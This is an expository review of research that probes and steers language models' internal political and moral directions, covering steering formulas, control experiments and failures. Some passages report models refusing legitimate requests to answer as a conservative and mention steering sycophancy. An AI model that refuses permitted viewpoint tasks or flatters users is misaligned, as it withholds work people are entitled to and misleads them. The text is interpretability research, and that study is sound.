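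The midpoint between the probe scores of a left and a right answer is fair only if the two answers are equally partisan. If the left answer is radical and the right one moderate, the midpoint is too far left, and a balanced answer appears conservative. Independent ratings can help match the two answers. *Framing the Narrative* rates free-text and multiple-choice answers on the same five-point scale, with neutral in the middle. Three judge models score each free-text answer without being told which model wrote it, the median becomes the final score, and human annotators check a sample. A researcher could choose left and right answers that are equally far from neutral on this scale, or set zero at the average probe score of answers rated neutral.

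Using a model's own centrist answers as the zero point would be less reliable. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models gave nearly the same answers when told to act as a centrist as they did with no persona, but their answers to individual questionnaire items placed them on the libertarian left. Measured against the centrist persona, these models would almost inevitably appear neutral.

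Comparing two models also requires a separate probe and reference scores for each. For the two versions of Llama, a researcher would fit a new probe to the base model's activations on the same tweets, check it on held-out tweets, and express each model's prompt scores relative to its own gap between the parties. The tuned model's range of 0.399 is 2.4 times its party gap of 0.166. If the base model's gap were about 0.73, its range of 1.753 would also be 2.4 times its gap, and the apparent compression would disappear. Tam's conclusion would be much stronger if the base model's gap were close to 0.166.

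## Steering the model along the direction

A probe can pick up information that the model never uses. If later layers don't use the direction that separates Democratic from Republican tweets, the internal score predicts the labels but has no effect on the model's text. To test for an effect, researchers change the activation along that direction and check whether the output changes.

Llama 2 shows why the check is needed. One of its attention heads in layer 26 predicts lawmakers' voting scores with a correlation of 0.840, close to the best head's 0.854. But when Kim and colleagues steered only heads in layers 22 to 32, the correlation between steering strength and the slant of the text was −0.022, compared with 0.540 for heads in layers 1 to 21. Most of the best predictors are in the middle layers, so the late group may have contained fewer heads, which would exaggerate the contrast. Even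 so, the late heads seem to carry political information that has little effect on what the model writes.

### Adding and removing a direction

The steering formula, *h*′ = *h* + *αω*, adds *α* to the score if *ω* has length 1. For example, with the earlier direction, (0.8, −0.6), the text with activation (1.0, 0.5) has a score of 0.5. Steering with *α* = −1 changes the activation to (0.2, 1.1) and the score to −0.5, so a right-leaning text now scores as left-leaning.

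The formula for removing the direction, or ablating it, is:

*h*′ = *h* − (*h* · *ω*)*ω*

For the same text, removal subtracts 0.5 × (0.8, −0.6) = (0.4, −0.3) and leaves (0.6, 0.8), which scores 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. The left-leaning text, with activation (0.2, 0.9) and a score of −0.38, becomes (0.504, 0.672) and also scores 0. Removal moves each activation by the size of its own score, which erases the differences between scores, whereas addition moves every activation by the same amount and preserves them.

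Since zero need not be politically neutral, a researcher can instead move every text to the score of a chosen reference activation *v*₀:

*h*′ = *h* − (*ω* · (*h* − *v*₀))*ω*

With a reference that scores 0.2, the first text becomes (0.76, 0.68), which also scores 0.2.

Kim and colleagues steer many attention heads at once. For each chosen head, they add *ασ̂θ̂* to the activation *x* at every token the model generates:

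*x*′ = *x* + *ασ̂θ̂*

Here *θ̂* contains the weights from that head's probe, and *σ̂* is an estimate of how much the head's activations normally vary. Scaling by *σ̂* shifts activations more in heads where they vary more.

### Where to push and how hard

Probe accuracy is an imperfect guide to the best layer for steering. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) chose layers by how far steering moved the model's answers on seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best layers were 11 to 13 in Llama 2, 12 to 16 in Llama 3.1 8B, and 17 to 19 of 28 in a Qwen model. Tam used probe results to choose layer 18 of the same Llama 3.1 model, two layers above Raj's range. Political slant may behave differently from sycophancy, but testing several layers would settle whether 18 is a good choice.

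Researchers who steer attention heads also choose how many to steer. Kim and colleagues tried six numbers between 16 and 96 and found that steering more heads worked better. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* steered 256 heads in Llama 3.1 8B, a quarter of the model's heads.

The value of *α* means little by itself, because activations differ in size between layers and models. Raj therefore reports strength as the length of the push divided by the average length of an activation at that layer. Tam's pushes were 15% to 30% of an activation's length, which is large compared with an activation's usual component along any one direction. In 4,096 dimensions, the component along a random direction is typically about 1/√4096, or 1/64, of the activation's length, so Tam's pushes were roughly 10 to 19 times as long. The ratio would be lower for a party direction if activations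 have larger components along it than along a random one.

The multilingual study's steering strength is easier to interpret because the researchers multiply *α* by the standard deviation of each head's scores. Each head's direction has length 1, so their main setting, *α* = 25, moves its score by 25 standard deviations. Ordinary scores rarely fall more than three or four standard deviations from the average.

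### Steered essays and completions

Kim and colleagues steered three models on nine issues, using six settings for the number of heads and seven strengths from −30 to 30, which produced 1,134 short essays for GPT-4o to rate. They checked GPT-4o's ratings against those of three Democrats, four independents and three Republicans.

With 64 or more heads, steering strength (positive is rightward) correlated with rated slant at 0.607 for Llama 2, 0.396 for Mistral and 0.381 for Vicuna. Squaring these correlations suggests that strength explains about 37% of the variation in the ranking of Llama 2's essays and about 15% for each of the other two models. These figures probably understate the effect on a single issue, because they pool issues on which the models' ordinary slant may differ. Steering worked most reliably on immigration and abortion, and least reliably on free speech and trust in science.

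In the sample texts on immigration, unsteered Llama 2 supported a path to citizenship while acknowledging concerns about border security. With steering at −20, it wrote about systemic injustice, and at 20 it called for merit-based immigration and warned against "socialism or globalism". The rightward text that defined marriage as between a man and a woman first said that people should be able to marry whomever they choose, regardless of gender. In that text, steering seems to have added a conservative position to the model's usual one without replacing it.

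Steering also worked on two events that took place after Llama 2's training data ended, so the direction does more than trigger memorised opinions about particular events. The events were a 2024 law on nuclear energy and the 2023 strike by American car workers. The researchers supplied a list of facts about each and generated 21 texts per event. The correlations were 0.479 for the law and 0.470 for the strike, just high enough to be statistically significant with so few texts. The model supported the nuclear law either way, stressing climate change and marginalised communities when steered left and dependence on Russia and China when steered right.

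At steering strengths beyond ±30, GPT-4o judged fewer than 40% of each model's texts coherent. At −50, Mistral kept repeating "or are not able to work". Milder steering changed the length of texts as well as their slant. On gun control and climate change, the models wrote much longer texts when steered left than when steered right.

Tam steered Llama 3.1 8B on 150 prompts about contested issues and describes three recurring effects. Sometimes the stance reversed. When steered left, the model completed "Medicare for All would" by describing a fairer and more effective system, and when steered right, it called the policy "a nightmare for taxpayers". Sometimes only the style changed. Steering in either direction produced opposition to repealing Obamacare, but one completion quoted the Democratic senator Harry Reid and the other cited medical associations. The model also invented quotations,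 such as a statement about a tax increase of 20% to 30% that the "nightmare" completion attributed to Mo Brooks, a Republican congressman.

The model usually attributed its invented quotations to real people on the appropriate side, and Tam takes this as a sign that the direction encodes who says what for which party. But the model also invented a newspaper byline when Tam removed the direction. Tam doesn't report how often the unsteered model makes up sources, so it is unclear whether steering makes invention more common or mainly changes whom the model misquotes.

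Tam gives examples but does not report how many of the 150 prompts shifted as intended. Three of the five contested prompts that Tam prints in full did so. In the other two, steering to the right still produced a left-leaning position on Obamacare and an argument that adding seats to the Supreme Court would be constitutional. Tam acknowledges in *The Neutral Mask* that steering sometimes moved text opposite to the expected direction.

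### Steered questionnaire answers

*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* tested whether steering changes stated answers. The researchers computed each head's direction from 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative English texts. They gave Llama 3.1 8B the Political Compass Test with 11 differently worded prompts. In English, the model's average position moved toward the intended side with every wording. The English directions also shifted its answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French.

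Transfer to other languages is good evidence that the direction doesn't depend on particular English words. Transfer can occur even if the directions in those languages differ from the English one, because steering along the English direction will have some effect wherever the two overlap. This may explain why steering transfers even though Nadeem and colleagues found that directions fitted separately in each language don't align. The size of the shift is harder to judge in some languages, because steering also produced more unusable answers. In Turkish, steering the model left raised the number of unusable answers from 0.6 to 32.8 on a test of 62 statements.

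In a fixed-choice test, steering may also push the model towards a particular option regardless of the option's meaning. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compared steering directions with five random directions of the same length under several ways of coding the answers. On a standardised scale, the effect averaged 4.94 with the original coding and about zero when the researchers reversed it. The multilingual study's directions come from political texts rather than answer options, so this problem is less likely to affect them. Reversing the numbered options, which run from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", would still be a useful check.

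Steering that works on fixed-choice questions may not work on free-form writing. Raj selected steering strengths on two-option questions, then had models write freely. For sycophancy, the average rating on a scale from 0 to 4 rose as intended, from 1.35 with negative steering to 2.29 with none and 2.77 with positive steering. For hallucination, steering in either direction raised the rating from 1.86 to about 2.08. Similarly, a political direction that changes a model's answers on the Political Compass might not change the slant of its essays.

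### Ruling out other explanations

A large enough push in any direction disturbs a model, which may itself change the measured output. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a study of steering in story generation, found that a random direction lowered its measure of social content by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two high strengths. At the lower of these strengths, pushing the model one way along the probe's direction raised the measure by 23.7 points relative to the random direction, and pushing it the other way lowered the measure by 17.8. Without the random direction for comparison, the researchers would have attributed the whole change to the probe's direction.

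The type of random direction matters as well. *SteerCheck* (2026) uses three:

- A completely random direction has only its length in common with the real one, so it tests whether any push of that size would do.
- A random direction within the eight dimensions along which activations vary most tests whether the effect comes from pushing where the model is already variable.
- A direction built from the same pairs of examples, but with the labels in each pair swapped at random, tests whether the labels matter.

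For Hu and colleagues' paired statements, the last of these would mean randomly swapping which statement in each pair counts as left.

Raj's experiments show how a political study could use such controls. Across 109 combinations of model, behaviour and strength, steering raised the average probability of the intended answer on held-out questions by 0.124, compared with 0.001 for random directions of the same length. The pushes that stayed within a limit on capability loss still made the models 6.6% worse at predicting ordinary text, as measured by perplexity, and lowered accuracy on a set of mathematics problems by about 10 percentage points, although most of the individual drops were within the margin of error. The judge of the free text didn't know which model or push had produced it.

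In the closest political equivalent, *Reading Between the Tokens* strengthened party-related vectors inside models on 1,280 non-political questions, such as which ice cream flavour a described person would order. This raised the score of the party's name as the next token, while random vectors of equal size had no significant effect. The vectors therefore promote party names even when the question isn't about politics, but this doesn't show that they change the slant of an essay.

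| Study | Random directions of equal size | Unrelated prompts | Fluency | How the researchers judged the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | None | None | GPT-4o rated coherence | GPT-4o saw only the text |
| Tam | None | Five everyday questions | No score | Examples, without blind raters |
| *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* | None | None | Count of unusable answers | Fixed scoring formula |
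| *Reading Between the Tokens* | Yes | 1,280 questions | No text to rate | Score of the party's name |

The lack of a comparison with random directions matters less for Kim and colleagues' results than for Tam's. Reversing the push reversed the shift in ratings across nine issues and three models, which a general disturbance to the models can't easily explain. Tam's results on everyday questions are harder to interpret. When asked where to move, the model recommended Austin, Portland, Denver and Seattle when pushed left, and cheaper cities such as Tulsa and Omaha when pushed right. The difference looks political, but two random pushes might also have produced different lists.

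Blind raters would help with Tam's examples too. Tam describes the court-packing completion after removal as left-leaning, but the printed text calls packing the court "a disaster for American democracy". Many readers would take that as a Republican argument against adding seats, though others might see a complaint about Republican appointments.

### A possible cause and an actual cause

Even a well-controlled steering experiment doesn't show that a direction produced the model's normal output, mainly because of how strongly it pushes the model along that direction. It shows only that the direction can change the output.

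In *The Neutral Mask*, the tuned model's scores on 84 unsteered prompts covered a range of 0.399. Tam's pushes along the full party direction moved the score by 6 or 12, which is 15 or 30 times that range. Suppose, for illustration, that each unit of score shifts a text's rating by 0.1 points on a seven-point scale. A push of 12 would then move the rating by 1.2 points, enough for raters to notice. Among unsteered texts, differences in score would change the rating by at most 0.04 points, too little to notice. In that case, steering would work well even though the direction explained almost nothing about how the model's ordinary texts differ in slant.

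Something similar happened in experiments that Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) report in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* They gave models prompts with scrambled examples of a task and added a steering vector meant to restore the task. A Qwen model had to put verbs into the past tense, and a Llama model had to translate English into Spanish. For comparison, they measured how much the activation changed naturally when the examples were correct.

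| Measure | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Length of steering vector, relative to the natural change | 77 times | 26 times |
| Effect at full length | 54% | 82% |
| Effect at natural length | 0.7% | 1.7% |

The effects are percentages of the improvement from copying the correct prompt's activations into the chosen layer and every later one. Copying the natural activation into the chosen layer alone did almost nothing. The vectors could produce the right answers, but not by recreating what the models normally do at that layer. A random-direction control wouldn't have revealed this. In Llama, vectors of the same length in other directions had little or no positive effect, so the vector was specific to the task even though it was unlike the natural change.

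Shih and colleagues also found a case where the model used the edited information. They trained a model to track the state of a puzzle through a series of moves, then altered its internal record of the current state. In two versions of the puzzle, the model applied the next move to the altered state in 80% and 91% of cases, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same kind. The puzzle's rules determined what should follow from each edit, but politics has no such rules, so researchers have to rely on making smaller shifts along the direction and on removing it.

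Removal is the more natural test because it takes away only what the model produced. If the party direction causes a model's usual lean, removing it should make the lean disappear. In Tam's experiments, this happened on some prompts but not others. The completion about Bernie Sanders became a plain description of the senator's career, but "Medicare for All would" still ended in "a step back for patient care and physician autonomy", and the completion on repealing Obamacare still leaned left. Tam suggests that the lean may be spread throughout the model's weights, that partisanship may occupy more than one direction, or that later layers may restore what was removed at layer 18. Any of these would mean that the direction is at most part of the cause. Setting the score to zero may also have moved some texts away from neutral. Tam doesn't print the unsteered completions for these examples, so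 readers can't tell how much removal reduced the lean.

*Reading Between the Tokens* comes closer to identifying an actual cause. Part of each layer's output is a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by a number that depends on the prompt. The researchers reversed the contribution of one party-related vector at a time, at the strength the model had given it, and kept only the vectors whose reversal made the party's name less likely. These vectors therefore help produce party names in the model's ordinary predictions. But these predictions are about how a described voter would vote, not the model's own stance. Researchers could apply the same procedure to essays that a model writes without a persona, and have raters compare the essays written with and without the reversal.

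## When steering fails or changes the wrong thing

A direction that changes a model's essays may have little effect on its other political outputs. In some experiments steering does almost nothing, and in others it produces refusals or moves the answer the wrong way. The outcome depends on the task, the model and probably the prompt format, so an internal score is a poor guide to outputs on which nobody has tested the direction.

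### The same direction on other tasks

Kim and colleagues tested the directions they had fitted to voting records on essays. Zhang fitted the same kind of directions in Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 and tested them on other tasks, starting with detecting political bias. GPT-4o mini wrote 240 one-sentence statements in the voices of 40 lawmakers on six subjects, including abortion and military aid to Ukraine. The steered model then labeled each statement as leaning liberal or conservative. Zhang averaged the labels at each of seven steering strengths, from −30 (left) to 30 (right), and correlated the averages with steering strength.

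| Model | 8 heads steered | 16 heads | 32 heads | 64 heads | 96 heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | −0.98 | −0.99 | −0.97 | −0.72 | −0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.88 | 0.43 | −0.55 | 0.94 | 0.83 |
| Qwen 2.5 | −0.67 | 0.35 | −0.99 | −0.91 | −0.81 |

According to Zhang, a negative figure means that pushing the model left made it call more statements conservative. The paper codes liberal as +2 and conservative as −2, which would give that pattern a positive sign, so either the coding or the signs must be misprinted. Zhang's diagram for Llama 2 supports the verbal description, since with 32 heads steered, the model called most statements conservative at a steering strength of −30 and most of the same statements liberal at 30. Zhang's explanation is that steering moves the model's own position, so a moderate statement appears to be on the right after a push to the left.

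These correlations measure how steadily the labels moved, not how far. With only seven averages, a correlation must exceed about 0.75 in absolute value to be statistically significant. Llama 3.1's correlations do so in three of its five settings, all with the opposite sign to Llama 2's. Zhang concludes that Llama 3.1 represents its own ideology and the bias it detects along one axis. A simpler possible explanation is that steering the model left makes it more likely to output the word "liberal", much as the vectors in *Reading Between the Tokens* made party names more likely on non-political questions. Having the model answer "A" or "B", with the meanings swapped half the time, would distinguish these explanations.

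The direction had less effect on simulated voting. Zhang asked each model whom a liberal or a conservative would vote for, Joe Biden or Donald Trump, in 40 differently worded prompts, and limited the steering strength to ±20 because ±30 often produced incoherent text. For the liberal persona, all three models overwhelmingly chose Biden at every strength. For the conservative persona, Llama 3.1 shifted as intended, but steering Llama 2 to the right made it choose Biden more often. The conference paper calls Qwen largely resistant to steering, while a later thesis by Zhang describes a modest shift to the right, so any effect on Qwen was probably small.

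Zhang takes the weak results as a sign that models represent voting separately from political discourse. Zhang adds that the persona prompt may already shift the activations so far that steering adds little. For the liberal persona, the task design could be a simpler explanation. "Biden" is the correct answer to a question about a typical liberal, and steering left can't raise a share already close to 100%. A model could keep answering "Biden" even if the direction strongly affected its own preferences, so a test without the persona would be better. The reversal in Llama 2 is harder to explain this way, because "Trump" would have been the correct answer for a conservative.

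The direction may also barely favour one candidate's name over the other. The model scores each possible next token by how well its final vector matches that token's stored vector, so a push directly affects the choice between the names only if it raises one score relative to the other. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that difference-of-means steering is stronger when a concept lines up with this output step. If a concept is present in the activations but doesn't line up, this kind of steering fails. Measuring how much each of Zhang's directions raises the score of "Trump" relative to "Biden" would test whether this applies to them.

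### Unequal pushes to the left and right

Zhang told Llama 2 to rewrite the 240 statements to be politically neutral, steered 32 attention heads at strengths of −30, 0 or 30, and had GPT-5 rate the results. Steering moved the rewrites in the intended direction both ways, but the quality of the text differed between left and right. In the printed example, on transgender rights, steering left added a fluent passage about "systemic oppression", while steering right produced text that stressed privacy and individual actions and then became incoherent. In bias detection, however, Zhang found that steering left was less effective than steering right.

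Zhang attributes these differences to pretraining and to later training that rewards socially acceptable replies. Both could contribute, but the experiments included no base models, so they can't separate the two. The model's usual output could also matter. Kim and colleagues found that unsteered Llama 2 already writes liberal-sounding statements, so steering it to the right may require a larger change in its writing than steering it to the left with an equal value of *α*.

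Steering can also introduce associations unrelated to votes. In the thesis, Zhang applied the voting-record method to Janus-Pro, a model that generates images as well as text. With the prompt "Hillary Clinton", a push of −100 produced a high-collared Zhongshan suit, bright spotlights and a surrounding crowd, while a push of 100 produced a black leather jacket and darker colours. These pushes were more than three times as strong as the largest in the text experiments, and Zhang describes no random pushes for comparison. Still, a direction fitted to congressional votes seems to have changed clothing and lighting, which suggests that it encodes stereotypes of the two sides as well as their policies.

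### Refusing instead of changing sides

A model may refuse to answer when steered to the right. In *Beyond the Surface*, Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025) steered the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B with two-option questions designed to identify liberal views. They computed difference-of-means steering vectors from 874 questions and kept 126 others for evaluation. When they steered each layer separately, the probability of a liberal answer ranged from nearly 100% to 45% in Gemma but only from 96% to 80% in Llama.

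Stronger steering to the right made Gemma give more conservative answers and almost never refuse, while it mostly made Llama refuse more. Llama also refused often when instructed to answer as a conservative without steering, so its refusals can't just be a side effect of disturbed activations.

Kabir and colleagues argue that Llama lacks "ideological depth". They think it has too few political concepts to reason as a conservative, so it refuses instead. Their main evidence is a count of sparse autoencoder features. They report that Gemma has 7.3 times as many political features as Llama, but this figure is the average ratio of features active on a political statement, and some of those features may represent grammar or sentence structure. Other counts in the paper give smaller ratios.

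| What the researchers counted | Gemma | Llama | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features active on the 126 statements | 18,458 | 4,412 | 4.2 |
| Features more strongly active on one side's answers | 334 | 167 | 2.0 |
| Features more often active on one side's answers | 368 | 157 | 2.3 |
| Features tested for their effect on output | 71 | 16 | 4.4 |

An autoencoder's design also affects how many features are active at once. Tam's autoencoder always had exactly 64 active features, however political the text was. The Llama autoencoder came from the base model, and its feature count could be distorted if it fits the tuned model poorly. The features' effects don't clearly favour Gemma either. Gemma's strongest feature scored 0.88 on a measure of influence over the next token, compared with 0.25 for Llama's, but the average score was higher in Llama (0.018) than in Gemma (0.002).

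Two results support the argument without relying on counts. GPT-4o mini could usually work out a statement's topic from descriptions of Gemma's active features, but mostly failed with Llama's. Removing a central political feature changed Gemma's reasoning consistently across related topics, but made Llama refuse more often. However, the first result depends on how well each autoencoder's features were described, and refusal training could also explain the increase in refusals.

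Alternatively, Llama may have the concepts but have learned during tuning not to take a conservative side. Several findings support this. Nourji's and Tam's probes both detected a strong partisan signal in Llama 3.1, and its base version wrote a fluent attack on Medicare for All without any steering. Llama's refusals were concentrated on socially disputed topics, which its training text probably covers at length. In Kashif and colleagues' experiments, the same tuned model also refused many prompts about nationality, which a shortage of conservative concepts can hardly explain.

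Trained refusal therefore seems the more likely explanation, although a probe's accuracy doesn't show that a model can argue from a conservative point of view. Removing the model's refusal direction and repeating the steering would test this. Coherent conservative answers would show that Llama already had the concepts, while liberal or muddled answers would strengthen Kabir and colleagues' case.

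### What an average can hide

The drop from 96% to 80% could also be an average of effects that partly cancel out. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of steering on individual questions in 40 datasets, mostly from the collection that Kabir and colleagues used. In several datasets, steering moved the model the wrong way on almost half of the questions. The effect often depended on whether the intended answer was "A" or "B", or "Yes" or "No", even though the researchers had balanced these options in the training data.

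Tan and colleagues also found that how well steering works depends mostly on the dataset, since similar datasets were easy or hard to steer in both of their models. This is a problem for a study that treats steerability as a measure of a model's ideological depth, because a different set of political questions might narrow the gap between Gemma and Llama, or reverse it.

Another check is whether the differences between the paired activations used to build a steering vector point the same way as their average. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* reports that steering works better when they do. Suppose the difference between a conservative and a liberal answer is (1, 2) for a question on abortion and (1, −2) for one on taxes. The average is (1, 0), and its cosine similarity with each difference is only 0.45, so steering along it fits neither topic well. With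 differences of (1, 0.2) and (1, −0.2), the average is the same but the similarity is 0.98. Kabir and colleagues' questions cover 12 topics, and low agreement among the differences for these topics in Llama could limit steering even if the model represented every topic clearly.

### Pushing single features

In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam steered with five individual autoencoder features to test how tuning changed the link between partisan directions and generated text. Two of the features respond to policy content, one to attacks on the Biden administration and the other to progressive advocacy. The other three respond mainly to style. Tam added each feature at layer 18 of the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, at strengths of ±3 and ±6, on 12 prompts, and used the full party direction as a control.

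Steering the base model with the anti-Biden feature produced text calling federal diversity programmes "a joke", and steering it with the progressive feature produced text calling them a moral imperative. The tuned model described the programmes even-handedly with either feature. When asked how to cook a steak, both models gave ordinary cooking advice even when steered with the anti-Biden feature. Tam concludes that tuning "severs the causal pathway" from these policy features to the text.

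The pushes were large compared with the natural difference between the parties. In Tam's data, the average internal scores of Republican and Democratic tweets differ by 0.166.

| Direction | Change in score at strength 6 | Size relative to the party gap |
|---|---|---|
| Full party direction | 12.00 | 72 times |
| Attacks on Biden | 1.46 | 8.8 times |
| Republican style on energy and taxes | 1.29 | 7.8 times |
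| Progressive advocacy | −1.28 | 7.7 times |
| Democratic institutional voice | −1.16 | 7.0 times |
| Formal discourse | 0.44 | 2.7 times |

A push with the anti-Biden feature thus moved the score by almost nine times the gap between the parties' averages, and the tuned model still wrote balanced text. The size of the push makes the tuned model's resistance more impressive, but it also means that the base model's reaction comes from activations far outside the ordinary range. That reaction is therefore weak evidence about how the base model's normal lean arises.

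The first row of the table doesn't add up if the party direction has length 1, because a push of 6 along such a direction raises the score by exactly 6. In general, pushing by 6 along a vector *u* changes the score by

6 × (*u* · *ω*)

A result of 12 requires *u* · *ω* to be 2. This would happen if Tam pushed along a vector of length 1 but computed the score with one of length 2, or used a vector of length √2 for both. Tam doesn't explain the doubling, but one of these is probably the cause.

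The steering scores and the tweet scores seem to be on different scales, so the length of the vector may not be the whole explanation. Elsewhere in the paper, the formal-discourse feature has a component of 0.027 along the party direction, so a push of 6 should change the score by about 0.16, but the change in the table is 0.44, or 2.7 times as much. If every steering score is 2.7 times too large for the comparison, the anti-Biden push is about 3.2 party gaps, which is still large.

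Tam also notes that the score moved equally in both models and takes this as evidence that the tuned model's representation still responds to steering while its writing does not. But adding the same vector changes the score by the same amount in any model, so the equal movement doesn't establish whether the change survives in later layers. Scoring each later layer with its own probe would show whether the tuned model cancels the change soon after layer 18 or carries it to the end without using it.

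### Why the same model changed in another experiment

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam steered the same tuned model to the right at the same layer, and its response about Medicare for All included the phrase "nightmare for taxpayers." The two experiments differed in at least three ways.

*The Amplifying Mirror* used the full party direction, while the printed examples in *The Neutral Mask* come from single features. At equal strength, the anti-Biden feature moves the score only 12% as far as the full direction (1.46 against 12). The feature also represents one kind of Republican message, whereas the full direction combines many.

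The steering strengths are difficult to compare because the pushes in *The Amplifying Mirror* were 15% to 30% of an activation's length, while those in *The Neutral Mask* were fixed at 3 or 6. A push of 6 is 30% of an activation of length 20. If the activations at layer 18 are shorter than that, the feature push of 6 was larger relative to the activation than any push in *The Amplifying Mirror*, and a lack of strength can't explain why it failed.

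The format of the prompts may matter most. In *The Neutral Mask*, the unsteered tuned model responds to "Medicare for All would" as an assistant and explains the proposal. In *The Amplifying Mirror*, it continues the sentence like a web page, sometimes with a newspaper byline and a date. Even with the party direction removed, it calls the policy a step back for patient care. The most natural explanation is that the first experiment marked the prompt as a user's message and the second supplied it as plain text. Without those markers, a tuned model can behave much like a base model, and its training to give balanced replies may have little effect.

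This is an inference from the printed outputs, and repeating both experiments with and without the markers would test it. If it is correct, the contrast between the papers depends less on steering than on whether the model was acting as an assistant.

"Severed" is therefore too strong a word for what tuning did. The full direction still changes the tuned model's text in at least one format. In the feature experiment, Tam also noticed a subtle shift in framing. When steered with the anti-Biden feature, the tuned model wrote about respecting the differences of all employees, and with the progressive feature it mentioned historical and systemic barriers. Kabir and colleagues also shifted the tuned model's stated answers slightly. The evidence is consistent with tuning having weakened the link, perhaps mainly in replies to users, and twelve prompts without blind ratings aren't enough to show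 that the link is gone.

### The best probe may not be the best steering vector

Some failures may come from using the wrong vector. Tam, Zhang, and Kim and colleagues all steered with a probe's weights, assuming that the direction that best detects a political slant is also good for changing it. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested that assumption for truthfulness and sentiment in three models, including the tuned Llama 3.1 8B.

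They compared a whole family of directions, given by

*w* ∝ (*Σ* + *λI*)⁻¹*Δ*

Here *Δ* is the difference between the two classes' average activations, *Σ* is a table of how the activations vary within each class, *I* is the identity matrix, and ∝ means the result is rescaled to length 1. When *λ* is small, the formula reduces the weight of anything that varies a lot among texts of the same class, which helps a probe ignore irrelevant differences. When *λ* is very large, *Σ* hardly matters and the direction becomes the plain difference of means.

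The four invented tweets from the section on finding a direction, whose activations vary mostly with the topic, show the effect.

| Value of *λ* | Direction |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 | (0.80, −0.60) |
| 12.5, the average variation within a party | (0.92, −0.39) |
| 125 | (1.00, −0.08) |
| Very large | (1, 0) |

The first direction separated the parties perfectly, but steering with it also changed the part of the activation that encodes the topic.

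A large push can appear effective because it disrupts the model, so Sadeghi and Becker compared directions using pushes that changed the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount. In all six combinations of model and concept, probing worked best when *λ* was about one to three times the average variation within a class. Its AUC was 0.96 to 0.98 there, but only 0.60 to 0.89 at the difference of means. Steering always worked best closer to the difference of means, with *λ* between 10 and 316 times that average. When they varied the layer, steering still worked best closer to the difference of means than probing did in 59 of 60 cases.

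For truthfulness, steering with the best probe had only 21% to 64% of the effect of the difference of means, but for sentiment the probe worked about equally well (99% to 111%). Some directions between the probe and the difference of means steered sentiment 27% to 56% more strongly than the difference of means, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the researchers used the same texts for probing and steering.

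Nobody has run this comparison for politics, and the study used directions computed from a formula, which may differ from a trained logistic probe. In Tam's results, the trained probe separated the parties' tweets much better than the difference of means did, so the two directions probably differ a good deal. Tam steered with the probe, which may explain some of the uneven and reversed effects. Repeating the 150 prompts with the difference of means, at a strength that has the same side effect on unrelated text, would show how much of those effects came from using the probe.

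Using one vector both to measure ideology and to steer the model also makes the results harder to interpret. If steering with a probe's weights fails, the model may still use the political information, but along a somewhat different direction. Successful steering with the difference of means, as in the multilingual questionnaire study, doesn't validate the scores of a separately trained probe. Researchers who want to connect the probe's scores to the steering results need to report the angle between the two vectors and test each one for both measurement and steering.

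For probes trained on voting records, an easy first step is to increase the penalty in ridge regression. A heavier penalty turns the weights toward the direction in which activations and voting scores rise together, which is the equivalent of the difference of means for graded labels. Kim and colleagues chose their penalty for accuracy, but a much heavier one predicted voting scores almost as well in Llama 2, so they could try steering with that one.

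## Directions for moral concepts and moral judgement

Moral views have no equivalent of lawmakers' voting scores, so researchers who look for moral directions take their labels from psychologists' collections of short scenarios, people's ratings of everyday acts, or sentences that another model wrote for the purpose. One method uses no labels. The formulas for fitting and steering are the same as for politics.

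A moral direction's meaning depends on the labels used to find it. A direction for a moral topic, such as care and harm, may respond as strongly to a text about a nurse comforting a patient as to one about a teenager laughing at an amputee on the subway. A direction for moral valence separates the two texts because one act is kind and the other is cruel. Neither direction necessarily predicts whether the model would choose to return someone's money or keep it.

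Much of this work relies on Moral Foundations Theory, which sorts moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity (also called purity), with liberty as a later addition. Psychologists group care and fairness as "individualizing" foundations and loyalty, authority and sanctity as "binding" ones. People who give more weight to the binding foundations tend to be more conservative. If the same link held in models, a moral direction could indirectly measure their political ideology.

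### Vectors for moral topics

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, computed a vector for each of the five moral foundations in 14 models (seven base models and their instruction-tuned versions). They used GPT-5 mini to expand a published set of one-sentence vignettes to about 200 per category. At each layer, a foundation's vector is the mean activation on its vignettes minus the mean activation on vignettes about breaches of social convention, such as bad manners.

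The vignettes on both sides of this subtraction describe someone misbehaving. The vector for care therefore marks a kind of wrongdoing and is not constructed to distinguish cruel acts from kind ones. It is a topic direction, although it may also reflect severity, since cruelty is usually worse than bad manners.

To test the vectors on ordinary writing, the researchers scored Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In the base models, posts about a foundation scored only slightly higher than non-moral posts. The median AUC across the seven models ranged from 0.562 for loyalty to 0.611 for authority, and the best model averaged 0.661. Tam's party probe did much better, but its test was easier because the tweets came from the same source as its training data. The moral figures are also slightly inflated, because the researchers used the layer at which each vector separated these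 same posts best. In the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, the vectors tended to score non-moral posts higher in 33% of layers, compared with 4% in the tuned version.

Sparse autoencoder features show in more detail what the vectors contain. In the tuned Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-5.1 assigned to authority one feature that responds to explanatory answers in an expert's tone and another that responds to job titles such as "assistant professor", and human reviewers accepted both. A feature assigned to care in a Qwen model responds to descriptions of healthy, low-calorie food. Other features fit their labels better, such as one that responds to accounts of atrocities. A text could therefore score high for authority merely because it sounds authoritative.

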